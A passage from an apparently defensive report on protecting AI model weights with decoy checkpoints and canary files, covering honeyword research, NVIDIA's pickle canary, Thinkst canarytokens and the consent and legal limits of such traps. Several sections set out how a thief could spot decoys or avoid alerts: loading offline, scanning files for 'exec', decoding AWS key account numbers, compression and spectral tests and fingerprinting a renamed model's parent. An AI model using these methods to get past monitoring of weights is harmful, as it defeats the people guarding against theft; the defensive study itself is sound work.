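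Controllers could reduce the problem by telling the testers about one decoy, the substitute target, but not about a second, an alarm placed elsewhere. The testers' behaviour around the second would be better evidence of how an unsuspecting thief would act, although they might guess that it was there. Controllers could also warn one red team about hidden decoys and not another, as in Tularosa, but they could not learn much from the comparison because a developer is unlikely to hire more than a few teams. Even with about 60 people on each side, Tularosa could not firmly establish that decoys reduced the theft of files.

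## Honeywords: measuring whether a thief can pick the real item

In the coin-toss test that Bowen and colleagues proposed, an attacker chooses between one decoy and one genuine document. Password researchers use a version with longer lists and have run it on millions of leaked passwords. This version comes from *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013), which proposed storing false passwords, called honeywords, beside each user's real one so that someone who steals the list does not know which to use.

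### How the scheme works

Most websites store a hash of each password, a scrambled form that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. A thief who steals the hashes can guess likely passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. Juels and Rivest assume that the thief recovers most of the passwords this way, using the thief's own computers, where the site can't detect the guessing. Some administrators set up fake accounts and wait for someone to log in to them, but a thief may be able to tell invented usernames from real ones. Honeywords are decoy passwords added to every genuine account instead.

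When a user chooses a password, the site generates *k* − 1 honeywords, shuffles them with the real password and stores the hashes of all *k*. The recommended *k* is 20. The site then sends the position of the real password to a separate, heavily protected server, the "honeychecker", and keeps no record of it.

At login, the site hashes the typed password and looks for the hash in that account's list. If nothing matches, the login fails as it would for any wrong password. If the entry at position 7 matches, for example, the site sends the user's number and the number 7 to the honeychecker. The login goes ahead if the real password is at position 7. If it isn't, someone has typed a honeyword, and the honeychecker raises an alarm. The site can then lock the account, or let the intruder into a honeypot and watch.

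A thief who breaks into only the honeychecker gets a list of positions but no passwords. The scheme also avoids a conflict in Bowen's list of properties, which requires a decoy to fool attackers but be obvious to honest users, because honest users remember their own password and don't need to know the honeywords exist.

### Flatness

To measure how well the honeywords hide the real password, Juels and Rivest imagine a thief who sees all *k* candidates and either picks one or walks away. A scheme is ε-flat if, for every possible thief who does pick,

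$$\Pr[\text{the first pick is the real item}] \le \varepsilon$$

A thief who picks at random from *k* candidates succeeds with probability 1/*k*, so the best possible value of ε is 1/*k*. With 20 candidates that is 5%, and a thief who tries one sets off the alarm at least 95% of the time.

A much less flat scheme can still expose a thief who uses many accounts. If each login has only a 25% chance of raising an alarm, the thief has under a 6% chance of logging in to ten accounts without raising one. Someone stealing model weights may need to pick correctly only once, so the odds on the first pick matter more to a developer.

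### Why real passwords stand out

The simplest way to make honeywords is to change the last few characters of the real password at random. Juels and Rivest noted that the real password can then be easy to spot, as it is among "57\*flavors", "57\*flavrbn" and "57\*flavctz". They described their methods that don't alter the user's choice of password as somewhat heuristic, with no guarantee of flatness.

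Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, measured how far four of these methods fell short. They used ten leaked datasets with 104 million passwords in total. In the main tests, they split a dataset in half, treated one half as the site's real passwords and generated 19 honeywords for each password. The simulated thief learned from the other half which passwords are popular and picked the most popular candidate on each list of 20.

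| What the thief knows | Real password picked first |
|---|---|
| Nothing that separates real from fake | 5% |
| How common each password is in a leak | 29–33% |
| Statistical models of how people build passwords | 34–49% |
| The user's personal details, such as name and birthday | 57–68% |

The 29–33% row shows the range of the methods' averages over the ten datasets, from 29.29% for the best method to 32.62% for the worst. Individual results ranged from 12% on a Chinese train-ticketing site to 55% on RockYou, a social site. The split also gave the thief unusually good information. When the thief had to learn from RockYou's mostly English passwords to attack Dodonew, a Chinese shopping site, success against one of the methods fell from 38% to 20%, still four times the intended figure.

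A thief can recognise real passwords because people favour certain strings that random replacement rarely produces. On Dodonew, "123456" was the real password of 1.44% of accounts, but the character-changing method produced it as a honeyword for only 0.0057%. A thief who sees "123456" on a Dodonew account's list can therefore be more than 99% sure that it is real.

A thief can also start with the easiest accounts. Wang and colleagues calculated that with perfect honeywords, a thief would find about 526 Dodonew passwords before making 10,000 wrong logins. Their attack found at least 710,930, out of about 8.1 million accounts.

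### Better decoys and the strongest possible attack

An obvious improvement is to draw the honeywords from a statistical model of real passwords, so that popular strings turn up as decoys too. Popularity alone then no longer helps the thief, who has to compare how often people choose a string with how often the generator produces it. Su, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword*, work out what a thief who knows both frequencies can achieve. If *P* is the probability that a user chooses a string and *Q* the probability that the generator produces it, then

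$$\Pr[\text{candidate } m \text{ is real}] = \frac{P_m/Q_m}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j/Q_j}$$

The thief's best first guess is the candidate with the highest ratio of how often people choose it to how often the generator produces it. Suppose people choose "123456" 5% of the time and the generator produces it 10% of the time, a ratio of 0.5. For "p@ssword" the figures are 4% and 1%, a ratio of 4. If a list contains these two and two other candidates with ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, the probability that "p@ssword" is real is 4/6.5, or 62%. The probability for "123456" is 8%, although people choose it more often.

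Wang and colleagues used ratios of this kind to attack honeywords drawn from two password models. The thief's first pick was right 18% of the time for one model and 26% for the other. The 18% was the lowest rate among the six methods they tested on Dodonew, but it was still more than three times the ideal.

Adding decoys lowers a thief's chance of picking the real password, but sometimes slowly. Su and colleagues consider a typical spread of password popularity, with honeywords drawn evenly from all possible passwords. Their formula puts the thief's chance at roughly 37% with 20 candidates per account, and they find that a site needs 175 candidates to bring it down to 20%.

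Adding decoys also can't reduce the thief's success rate below the share of users whose passwords the generator can never produce. *Q* is zero for such a password, so it must be real wherever it appears. If a tenth of users have one, the thief succeeds at least 10% of the time. Juels and Rivest give "NewtonSaid:F=ma" as a password that a person might well choose but a generator almost certainly wouldn't produce.

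A good imitation needs a lot of examples. For a set of about five million passwords, Su and colleagues estimate that it takes nearly 30 million samples to keep the strongest thief from beating a blind guess by more than ten percentage points. An AI developer has at most a modest number of its own real checkpoints, too few to learn their typical features this way. Most thieves will have seen even fewer, but an insider may have seen them all.

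In a later paper, *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, Huang, Bauer and Reiter consider a stronger but realistic thief who has the same users' passwords from other sites. They found that when people choose their own passwords, no existing generator came close to the ideal on both missed thefts and false alarms. The nearest equivalent for weights would be a thief who already has an earlier model from the same developer.

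False alarms matter because someone who has not stolen anything can type a honeyword. If a site makes 19 honeywords by changing two digits of the real password, a person who knows the password has a 19% chance of typing one of them in a single guess. *Bernoulli Honeywords* (Wang and Reiter, 2024) proposes making every possible password except the real one a honeyword independently, with the same fixed probability, so that this risk is easy to calculate. If that probability is one in a thousand, ten different wrong guesses by someone who hasn't seen the list will raise a false alarm about 1% of the time, whatever they know about the user. Popular passwords are again the weak point, because a thief who has the list can pick the most popular candidate. A user whose password is the most popular of all gets no protection.

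All these figures come from simulations and mathematics. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) reports that no major login platform has adopted honeywords, partly because there is no standard way to add them to existing systems. So there is little evidence of how real password thieves behave when they know most of the candidates are traps.

### One real checkpoint and four decoys

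Suppose a developer keeps one real checkpoint and four decoys in the same store, and an alarm sounds if anything other than a few approved jobs copies a decoy. A thief who can't tell the five files apart has a 20% chance of picking the real one. If the thief can rule out three decoys by some flaw, such as a wrong file size, the chance rises to 50%.

| Decoys the thief can exclude | Chance of picking the real checkpoint | Chance of setting off the alarm |
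|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

A tell can do this much damage without being conclusive. Suppose staff have opened 90% of real checkpoints in the past month but only 30% of decoys, and the thief sees recent use on two of the five files. The likelihood ratio of real to decoy is 3 for each of those two files and 1/7 for each of the others, so a thief who picks one of the two has a 47% chance of being right.

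Adding more decoys with the same fault is a poor remedy. If the fault lets a thief rule out three quarters of 20 decoys, five remain, and the thief's chance of picking the real weights is one in six rather than one in 21. The developer would also have to store 20 terabytes of decoys, at a terabyte each. Fixing the fault in the original four decoys would bring the chance back to one in five with no extra storage.

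The comparison with passwords fails in several ways, most seriously because a thief can copy all five files and test them in private. Stolen passwords have to be tried on the site's own login page, where defenders can see each wrong choice. An alarm that waits for someone to use the decoy may therefore sound only after the real weights have been stolen. If the alarm sounds as soon as copying starts, a thief who takes everything is sure to trigger it and has five times as much to copy. Flatness matters most when the thief can copy only one file, or when defenders respond fast enough that a wrong first pick ends the theft.

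Hiding which checkpoint is real is also harder. A website can rely on the user's memory and the honeychecker to identify the real password, but software that runs a model has to load the right file. If a settings file on the same network names that file, a thief who reads the settings doesn't need to guess. A developer could copy the honeychecker's design and have a separate server translate a job's request into a file location, though nobody is known to have built this for weights.

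Perfect flatness has a drawback for model weights that it doesn't have for passwords. Juels and Rivest describe a method that achieves it with any list of passwords, in which the defender writes down *k* candidates and then chooses one at random to be the real password. The rest are worthless to a thief because the site won't accept them. A developer could train five equally good models and choose one at random to be the real one, but the other four would be just as useful to a thief. A checkpoint is valuable for what is in the file, so a harmless decoy must differ from the real checkpoint somewhere, and it can be flat only for a thief who hasn't yet looked there.

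Controllers could measure flatness for that early stage without exposing any weights by showing 20 outside specialists only the file listing and asking each to pick the real checkpoint. If the specialists were guessing blindly, the chance of eight or more being right would be about 3%. If each had a 50% chance of being right, it would be about 87%. The controllers should repeat the test with several sets of files, because all 20 people may favour the same file for the same mistaken reason, and a single set might fool everyone by luck.

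### When only the decoy is within reach

Flatness applies when the real and fake items sit side by side. In many exercises the real checkpoint won't be present, so the chance of picking it is zero however crude the decoy is, and a low score doesn't measure the decoy's quality. The relevant measure in those exercises is whether the tester believes the decoy is real.

That belief depends on more than the file. The same ratio applies, but it multiplies the odds that the tester had in mind beforehand:

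$$\text{odds that the file is real} = \text{odds before looking} \times \frac{P}{Q}$$

A perfect imitation has a ratio of 1, so examining it does not change an attacker's odds that the weights are real. A spy who has broken into a developer's main store may already be nearly certain that the weights there are real. A hired tester who assumes that no developer would let outsiders take real weights starts with a probability close to zero, and improving the decoy will not raise it.

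To learn how testers would treat a real checkpoint, controllers could ask them during the exercise, before revealing anything, how likely they think the file is to be genuine. The question would have to cover several files, or it would give the decoy away. Thieves who take nothing also need to be counted, because flatness leaves them out. An intruder who suspects a trap and leaves the weights alone is a good result for a defender, but in an exercise it means that nobody has tested the route for getting the weights out.

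## NVIDIA's canary model file, which reports when it is loaded

A thief who copies several checkpoints can test them in private. NVIDIA's AI Red Team built a canary file for this situation. It is a working model with a few extra instructions that send a signal over the internet when someone loads it. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes the design, which James Ruiz, a cadet at the United States Military Academy, prototyped with the team.

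The canary relies on pickle, a format Python programs use to save objects, including many AI models. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call any Python function. Anyone who loads a stranger's pickle file therefore lets the stranger run code on their machine. Security specialists normally treat this as a weakness, but NVIDIA's team realised that a model's owner could use it to detect theft.

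### One file, from creation to alert

A security engineer asks Thinkst, a company that sells decoys, for a unique domain name and attaches a note of where the file will go. A script adds code to a copy of a model so that the copy looks up that name when someone loads it but otherwise works exactly as before. The engineer uploads the copy to a place where honest staff are unlikely to look.

An intruder can download the file without triggering an alert. When the intruder loads the model, perhaps months later, the added code looks up the unique name's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and the query reaches a Thinkst server. Nobody has a legitimate reason to look up that name, so Thinkst sends the engineer an alert with the note attached, and the engineer knows which store to investigate.

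NVIDIA's published demonstration uses a model made with scikit-learn, a library mostly for simpler kinds of machine learning, and the original file is less than 500 bytes long. The method should also work on much larger pickle files, including those from PyTorch, the software behind many large models. The example names the decoy "super_secret_model.pkl", which is probably too enticing, judging by the Honeyquest results.

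### What the alert proves

The alert proves only that some computer looked up the name. Most likely someone loaded the file, but a security product that opens suspicious files in a test environment could also trigger the alert. The alert may not show where the thief is, because the query usually arrives from an internet provider's DNS server rather than the thief's machine.

The alert can also come very late. By the time it arrives, the thief already has the file and may have taken real weights on the same visit, although NVIDIA presents the alert as a way to catch a problem early. The defenders would still learn about a break-in they had missed, but if the alert comes several months later, they may no longer have the logs that show how it happened.

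An alert on loading does not show whether anyone noticed the copying. If testers carry a decoy past every control and then load it, the alert will sound, and a careless evaluator could count that as a detection. Testers may also have no reason to load the file, since their task was to steal it. Controllers who want to test the canary would have to ask them to load it, and should record the times of the copying and the alert separately.

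### Three ways the alert can fail

The simplest way to avoid triggering the canary is to load the model on a machine with no internet connection. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* that canaries designed to send an alert to their owner fail when the thief works offline. A DNS lookup is harder to block than most signals, because a network that forbids direct connections to the internet may still pass on DNS queries. But a spy agency that has stolen a valuable model could easily run it on an isolated network.

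A thief can also search the file for commands without running them. In NVIDIA's example, the altered file contains "exec", a Python command for running code, in readable text, and the original does not. Some loading software can also read the numbers in a pickle file while refusing to run anything else. These precautions are sensible for any file from an unknown source, so a thief might take them without suspecting a canary.

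The third problem is that a safetensors file has nowhere to put the signal, because it holds only the model's numbers and a short description of how they are arranged, with no instructions to run. NVIDIA prefers such formats and offers the canary to organisations that still have reasons to use pickle. If a developer keeps its real weights in safetensors, a lone pickle file among them would look odd. Keeping the real weights in pickle to help the decoy blend in would not be worthwhile, because it would expose staff to malicious model files.

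### An alert when someone reads the file

The storage system, rather than the model file, can send the alert. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a service that places decoy resources in a customer's own Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account and sends an alert when an intruder interacts with them. A developer could set up a similar alert on a decoy checkpoint. The file would not need to contain code, so it could be in any format.

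| Situation | Alert on loading | Alert on reading |
|---|---|---|
| Thief copies the file but never runs it | Silent | Sounds |
| Thief runs the file offline | Silent | Has already sounded |
| File is in safetensors format | Impossible | Sounds |
| Backup job copies the file | Silent | False alarm, unless exempt |
| Thief takes the file from an unmonitored backup | Sounds if the thief loads it online | Silent |

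Alerts triggered by reading a file also take time to arrive. Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, which covers planted AWS keys rather than model files, warns that Amazon's logging can delay the alert by 2 to 30 minutes. If an alert on a one-terabyte checkpoint took 30 minutes, a thief copying at 100 megabits per second would have about 2% of it by then. At 10 gigabits per second, the thief would have all of it in about 13 minutes. An exercise could measure the delay with a full-size decoy and compare it with the copying time at the speeds the network allows.

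The two alerts cover different stages of a theft, so a developer that uses pickle could put both on one file. The alert that goes off when the file is read is much more useful for testing the controls around real weights, because defenders can still stop the copying at that point.

### Recognising a canary without setting it off

A developer that uses safetensors could still plant a decoy password or key beside the checkpoint, such as one of Thinkst's AWS keys. These look like the credentials that programs use to access a company's cloud account, but they have no permissions, and any attempt to use one alerts the owner. Many organisations plant them, so they are a good test of whether attackers can learn to recognise a widely used decoy.

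Thinkst's free decoys were fairly easy to recognise. In *Honeysweeper*, Msaad, Srinivasa and colleagues (2023) built a tool that identified 14 of the 20 types without setting off an alert. Many contained Thinkst's internet address. Running the free software on a private server removed the address, but the decoys still had fixed-length identifiers, and the documents came from templates that gave them the same size and old creation dates. The researchers recommended varying all of these.

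They also noticed that the free AWS keys began with the same 12 characters. In 2023, the security researcher Tal Be'ery explained this by working out that part of an AWS key encodes the number of the account that issued it. Ayrey (2024), in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off*, describes how Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, then collected about 500 canary keys from public code and found that they came from only about half a dozen accounts. The company's tool TruffleHog, which searches for exposed passwords and keys, can now check a key's account number against those accounts without contacting Amazon, so no alert goes off.

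Ayrey concedes that this helps attackers, but argues that they would have found the method anyway and that defenders need to scan their own systems without setting off false alarms. The list does not include Thinkst's paid keys or keys from customers' own servers.

Thinkst had already argued, in *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022), that recognizing a canary matters only if an attacker can do it without triggering the alert. The company was concerned then that Amazon did not log every use of a key, so it added a second check, based on Amazon's own report of when each key was last used. That report can be four hours out of date and doesn't include the intruder's address, but it catches uses missing from the logs. It can't catch Ayrey's method, which never uses the key, so the free keys on Ayrey's list had failed by Thinkst's own standard.

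Thinkst is not known to have replied to Ayrey directly. It argued more generally in *I'm Running Canaries, but…* (2019) that attackers usually arrive knowing little about a network and can't tell whether it holds five traps or five hundred. This argument is reasonable when an intruder has to judge decoys one at a time, but much weaker when a program can pick out every decoy from a known supplier.

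The paid keys did work against a real intruder the following year. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) reports that in April 2025 someone exploited a faulty automated workflow at the company and stole passwords and keys, including planted ones. The intruder ran TruffleHog to find out which keys were valid. TruffleHog didn't recognise the paid key as a canary, so it tested the key with Amazon, which set off the alert. Grafana says TruffleHog would have recognised a free key without testing it. It also says its teams contained the intrusion within minutes.

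Truffle Security could build its list because thousands of organisations used keys from the same few accounts. A developer that makes its own decoy weights avoids this problem at first, but if it uses one script for all of them, a thief who has studied one decoy may be able to recognise the rest. Msaad and colleagues accept that their tool will sometimes mistake a genuine file for a decoy, since an attacker loses more by setting off an alarm than by skipping a real file. This trade-off doesn't suit a thief who wants one particular checkpoint, because skipping the real file would mean leaving without it.

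### Decoys that fit the organisation

Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, tries to make planted credentials more convincing by tailoring them to the organisation. The program takes details such as the company's internet domain, the names of its services and its database addresses, and puts them into the decoys. Weinberg compared 32 tailored decoys with 32 generic ones, covering eight types of credential at four invented organisations, and gave each a believability score:

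$$B = 0.2S_v + 0.3S_c + 0.2S_n + 0.3S_h$$

Here *S<sub>v</sub>* measures whether the format is valid, *S<sub>c</sub>* whether the content fits the organisation, *S<sub>n</sub>* whether the characters look statistically normal, and *S<sub>h</sub>* "human acceptance". The tailored decoys averaged 0.78 and the generic ones 0.58. Weinberg also reports that human acceptance rose from 6% to 100%.

However, no humans took part. The human acceptance score is calculated with a formula that depends mostly on how well the content fits the organisation, which the program measures partly by looking for company details that PHANTOM inserted. The tailored decoys were also harder for three simulated scanners to detect, but one of those scanners looks for the same details and another looks for generic phrases that PHANTOM leaves out. Putting the published averages into the formula gives 0.83 and 0.43, which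 don't match the scores.

The AWS keys show how a decoy can pass such a test and still be easy to spot. PHANTOM puts 17 random characters after the standard prefix, while the keys that Msaad and colleagues print have 16. PHANTOM's format check also expects 17, so it accepts the error. None of the simulated scanners decodes account numbers, so the experiment can't show whether tailoring would defeat Ayrey's method. A decoy should probably match its surroundings, but PHANTOM provides little evidence of how much this helps against a real attacker.

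### Consent and the law

A canary model runs code on a computer that the model's owner doesn't control. In an exercise, that computer belongs to the testers, who should agree to this beforehand. Telling them which file contains the code would spoil the test, but the contract could say that some files may look up a domain name when loaded, and do nothing else. Even a general warning may change how the testers behave, as it did in the Tularosa study. The testers should also delete their copies afterwards, because loading a forgotten one months later could set off a real emergency response.

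Unlike a participant in a security exercise, a real thief has not consented to countermeasures. In *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution*, Weinberg (2025) distinguishes active hack-back, in which a victim breaks into or disrupts the attacker's systems, from passive methods, in which the thief triggers something hidden in the stolen data. Weinberg notes that active methods risk breaking national and international law, and discusses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against computer intrusion. Passive methods range from files that send a signal to files designed to crash the thief's analysis tools.

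A method described as passive may still be illegal. A DNS lookup reveals little and does no damage, so it is probably the easiest signal to defend legally. NVIDIA suggests that the added code could also gather details about the machine it runs on, which looks more like searching someone else's computer. That computer may not belong to the thief, since intruders often work through machines they have hacked. If a stolen model leaks publicly, the code could also run on the computers of thousands of people who had no part in the theft.

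Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, which reproduces a US government security control, advises that some decoys may need a legal review before use. A canary model should get a review in every country where the developer expects it to run. An alert triggered when someone reads the file mostly avoids the legal problem because it runs only on the developer's own systems, and a watermark can identify a stolen copy without running code on the thief's machine.

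## Whether a thief could tell a fake checkpoint from a real one

A thief can see a checkpoint's name, size and location in a file listing. A thief with read access can also examine part of the file before deciding whether to copy the rest, but usually can't run the model until they have all of it.

No known experiment has measured how many decoy checkpoints attackers recognise. Researchers have measured what trained weights look like for other reasons, mostly to compress model files or to find out whether one model derives from another. Any conclusions about decoys have to be inferred from those measurements.

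A developer could choose from at least six kinds of decoy. (An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights.)

| Decoy | Cost | Harm if it leaks | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | Almost none | None | A look at a few thousand of its numbers |
| Random numbers with a realistic spread | Almost none | Little, though the layout may reveal the real architecture | Missing patterns within each matrix |
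| Renamed open-weight model | A download | Little | A match with the public original |
| Small model trained for the purpose | Modest | Usually little | Its size, or weak results when it runs |
| Developer's own retired model | Almost none | Possibly serious, because it works | Differences from the current model when it runs |
| Encrypted file whose key is gone | Almost none | None if the contents are junk | Nothing in the file, but perhaps the missing key |

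### Size and signs of use

A developer can make a file of filler any size, but a working model's size depends on how many parameters it has. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at 811.71 GB. A supposedly secret checkpoint of exactly that size would remind many thieves of Llama.

A small model has the opposite problem, since eight billion weights at two bytes each fill only 16 GB. *MimosaNet* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) describes a way to add neurons to a network without changing its answers, by splitting some neurons into several and inserting others that cancel each other out. The researchers argue that an outsider would find the added neurons extremely hard to pick out. They designed the method to make a stolen network fail if the thief altered it, and they tested it only on tiny networks. It would probably not work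 for padding a decoy, because the altered networks began to lose accuracy when the weights changed by about one part in ten million, and rounding a weight to bfloat16, a common format, can change it by up to 0.4%.

Signs of use are harder to fake than size. A thief could identify the real checkpoint from the settings that name it, or from its access records, because each serving machine loads the file when it starts. In *ZipNN*, Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) tested a cluster where each worker process could read from shared storage at 8 GB a second, fast enough to load a terabyte in about two minutes. In a large service, the real checkpoint's records would show full reads from many machines throughout the day, while a decoy's might show only one upload.

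A developer could have legitimate jobs load the decoy too, but those loads would also trigger alerts. If servers load a decoy 50 times a day and an intruder reads it once a year, only about one alert in 18,000 is real. The developer could ignore alerts from the serving machines, but an intruder may be on one of them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume such an attacker in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

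A decoy with a good reason to be idle may be a better choice. Developers save many intermediate checkpoints during training, and most probably sit unread afterwards. A checkpoint from late in a training run would still tempt a thief.

A fake snapshot has to resemble the real ones around it. Hershcovitch and colleagues compressed three variants of the language model RoBERTa separately, which reduced them to 83.7% of their size on average. Compressing only the differences between pairs reduced those to 56%. A thief could run the same test on neighbouring snapshots, and a file of noise would stand out because it has so little in common with the others.

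The conflict matters much less when the decoy is a substitute target in an exercise. The file no longer has to go unread, so the serving jobs can load it as often as they load the real model. The defenders then have to pick out the testers' read from hundreds of legitimate ones, as they would with a thief reading the real weights.

### The compression test

If a decoy is set up to send an alert when someone reads it, even a brief look inside will trigger the alert. Testing part of the file therefore helps a thief most when there is no such alert, or when the thief has accepted that risk and is deciding whether to copy the rest.

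One simple test is to see how much the file shrinks. A bfloat16 number has 16 bits, of which one is for the sign, eight are for the exponent and seven are for the fraction. Its value is

$$(-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent}-127} \times 1.\text{fraction}$$

A weight's exponent gives its rough size, and the fraction gives its exact value. Nearly all trained weights lie between −1 and 1, and few are extremely close to zero, so most of the 256 possible exponents never appear. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that the seven most common exponents covered over 95% of the weights in the models it examined.

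The information in the exponent is its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

where *p*(*x*) is the share of weights with exponent *x*. If all 256 exponents were equally common, *H* would be 8 bits. In trained models it is about 2.6 bits, while the sign and fraction use nearly all of their space. A real file should therefore shrink to about

$$\frac{1 + 2.6 + 7}{16} \approx 66\%$$

of its original size, while random bytes should not shrink at all.

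Measurements agree closely with this. Hershcovitch and colleagues compressed five bfloat16 models to between 66.3% and 67.4% of their original size, using one gigabyte from the middle of each large file. Zhang, Sui and colleagues got 68–70%, probably because their format was designed for quick unpacking on graphics chips. *NeuralZip* (2026) reports exponent entropy ranging from 2.7 to 3.3 bits across models, which would put some files at about 71%.

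A thief could recognize a fake checkpoint made of random bytes by reading a few thousand numbers from it as bfloat16, with little need for a compression program. About half of the numbers would be larger than 1 in magnitude, some would be around 10<sup>38</sup>, and roughly one in 256 would be infinite or not a number. A thief who compresses the file to shorten the theft would also notice that it doesn't shrink.

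But passing the compression test does not show that anyone trained the file. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) calculates that numbers with a bell-curve distribution have exponents with between 1.6 and 2.67 bits of entropy. For a standard bell curve the entropy is about 2.5 bits, so a file of such numbers should also shrink to about 66% of its original size. In support of this, Hershcovitch and colleagues randomly shuffled a model's numbers, which would ruin the model, and found that its exponents compressed almost exactly as well as before. Random numbers with a realistic spread should therefore pass the test, though nobody is known to have tried this with a decoy.

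The 66% figure also applies only to bfloat16. Ordinary 32-bit models shrink to about 83% of their original size, but rounding after training can bring that down to 34%. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports that 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point weights still compress. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that some models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, did not compress at all. Random bytes labelled as GGUF might pass the compression test, but a thief could still unpack and inspect the numbers.

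### Noise that resembles trained weights

A decoy made of random numbers also needs a believable layout. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) explains that a safetensors file begins with a list of the model's matrices and their names, shapes and positions. A thief has to read only a few kilobytes to see this list. The defender must either copy the real layout, which reveals the architecture, or invent one that an expert might find odd.

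The numbers can imitate more than the overall spread. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares models by how the standard deviation of certain weights changes from layer to layer. A defender could generate noise with the same standard deviation as each real layer, and the fake would match the real model on this measure. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a measure called spectral energy,

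$$t(W) = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where the σ<sub>*i*</sub> are the singular values of a matrix *W*, meaning the amounts by which it stretches inputs in different directions. But this equals the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the matrix. Noise with the right spread would therefore match on this measure too.

The individual singular values are more revealing. In a square matrix with *n* rows of independent random numbers, the largest singular value is close to 2*s*√*n*, where *s* is the numbers' standard deviation. With 4,096 rows, that is 128*s*. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common finding that well-trained networks have a "heavy tail", with some values much larger than the rest. A thief could look for values well above 128*s* in a single matrix of only about 34 MB.

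A determined defender could probably copy the spectrum of a real model's matrices as well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that rotating a matrix leaves the shape of its spectrum unchanged. The defender could multiply each matrix of a real model by a random rotation on both sides. Each result would have exactly the original singular values, but the rotations in one layer would not match those in the next, so the model would produce nonsense. This is only an inference from the mathematics, and staff making such a decoy would need access to the real weights.

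### Finding a renamed model's parent

A renamed open-weight model passes all these tests because it is a genuine model, but a thief can download the original and compare the weights. If the developer changed only the name, checking a few thousand weights would expose the decoy. If the developer also trained the model further, the thief could test whether it came from the original using methods that researchers developed to settle disputes about copied models.

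*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether two models began from the same weights. The test matches each neuron in one model to the most similar neuron in the other. If the models began from the same weights, neuron 1 tends to match neuron 1, neuron 2 to match neuron 2, and so on. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so independent models would line up like this only by chance, and the researchers can calculate an exact p-value. The test still linked one model to its original after 750 billion tokens of extra training.

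Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only a small part of the file. It compares about half a million numbers from each large matrix, always from the same positions, with stored samples from 37 public models. This takes about two minutes for a model with seven billion numbers. The amount it reads depends mainly on the number of matrices and hardly on their size, so it would probably read a smaller share of a terabyte checkpoint with much larger matrices.

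Two other methods require the thief to run the model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses patterns inside the model that are linked to refusing requests. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) repeatedly asks a model for one-token answers and compares how often each appears.

| Method | What the thief uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 |
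| Bin Adil and Aamir | 100–300 MB of a 15 GB file | Right parent for 13 of 13 models, no false match in 107 pairs |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | The weight matrices | 126 of 128 models placed in the right one of eight families |
| *A Behavioral Fingerprint* | The running model | Right family for 76 of 76 models |
| *One Token Is Enough* | About 100 short answers | Error rate below 11% when checking a model's identity |

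These are good results, but most of the tests were easier than a thief's task. With no errors in 107 pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be about 3%. Choosing among eight families is also easier than deciding whether a file comes from any public model. In the tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, Llama 2 scored 0.92 for similarity with the first Llama, though they count the two as unrelated, while a merged model scored only 0.80 with one of its parents. No single cut-off would classify both pairs correctly. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 29 pairs, calls for more study of larger models, deliberate disguise by further training, and chance matches in big collections.

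The defender can also disguise the model. *FNF* (2026) notes that reordering and rescaling a model's weights can defeat simple comparisons while leaving its answers unchanged. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that reordering defeats three of their tool's four kinds of evidence. The fourth uses singular values, which reordering does not change. Zhu and colleagues' second test realigns the neurons before comparing the models, and it found every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained whole layers. Disguise would therefore stop a thief with a simple tool but probably not an expert.

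Training a new model on an open model's answers would leave no link in the weights for these methods to find. It would also take far more work than renaming a download.

Even a correct match does not prove that the file is a decoy, because companies sometimes build on open models. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French developer Mistral, derived from Meta's Llama 2. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* found a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's. A match would be much more suspicious if the developer were known for training its models from scratch.

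Chen and colleagues found that spectral energy could distinguish models of different sizes in the same series from models of independent origin, which older methods did poorly. A thief who already has another model from the developer could use this method to check a suspect file. A retired model from the same series would probably pass because the two models are related.

### What a short run reveals

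A run mainly affects how long the decoy keeps the thief busy, because the copying is already over.

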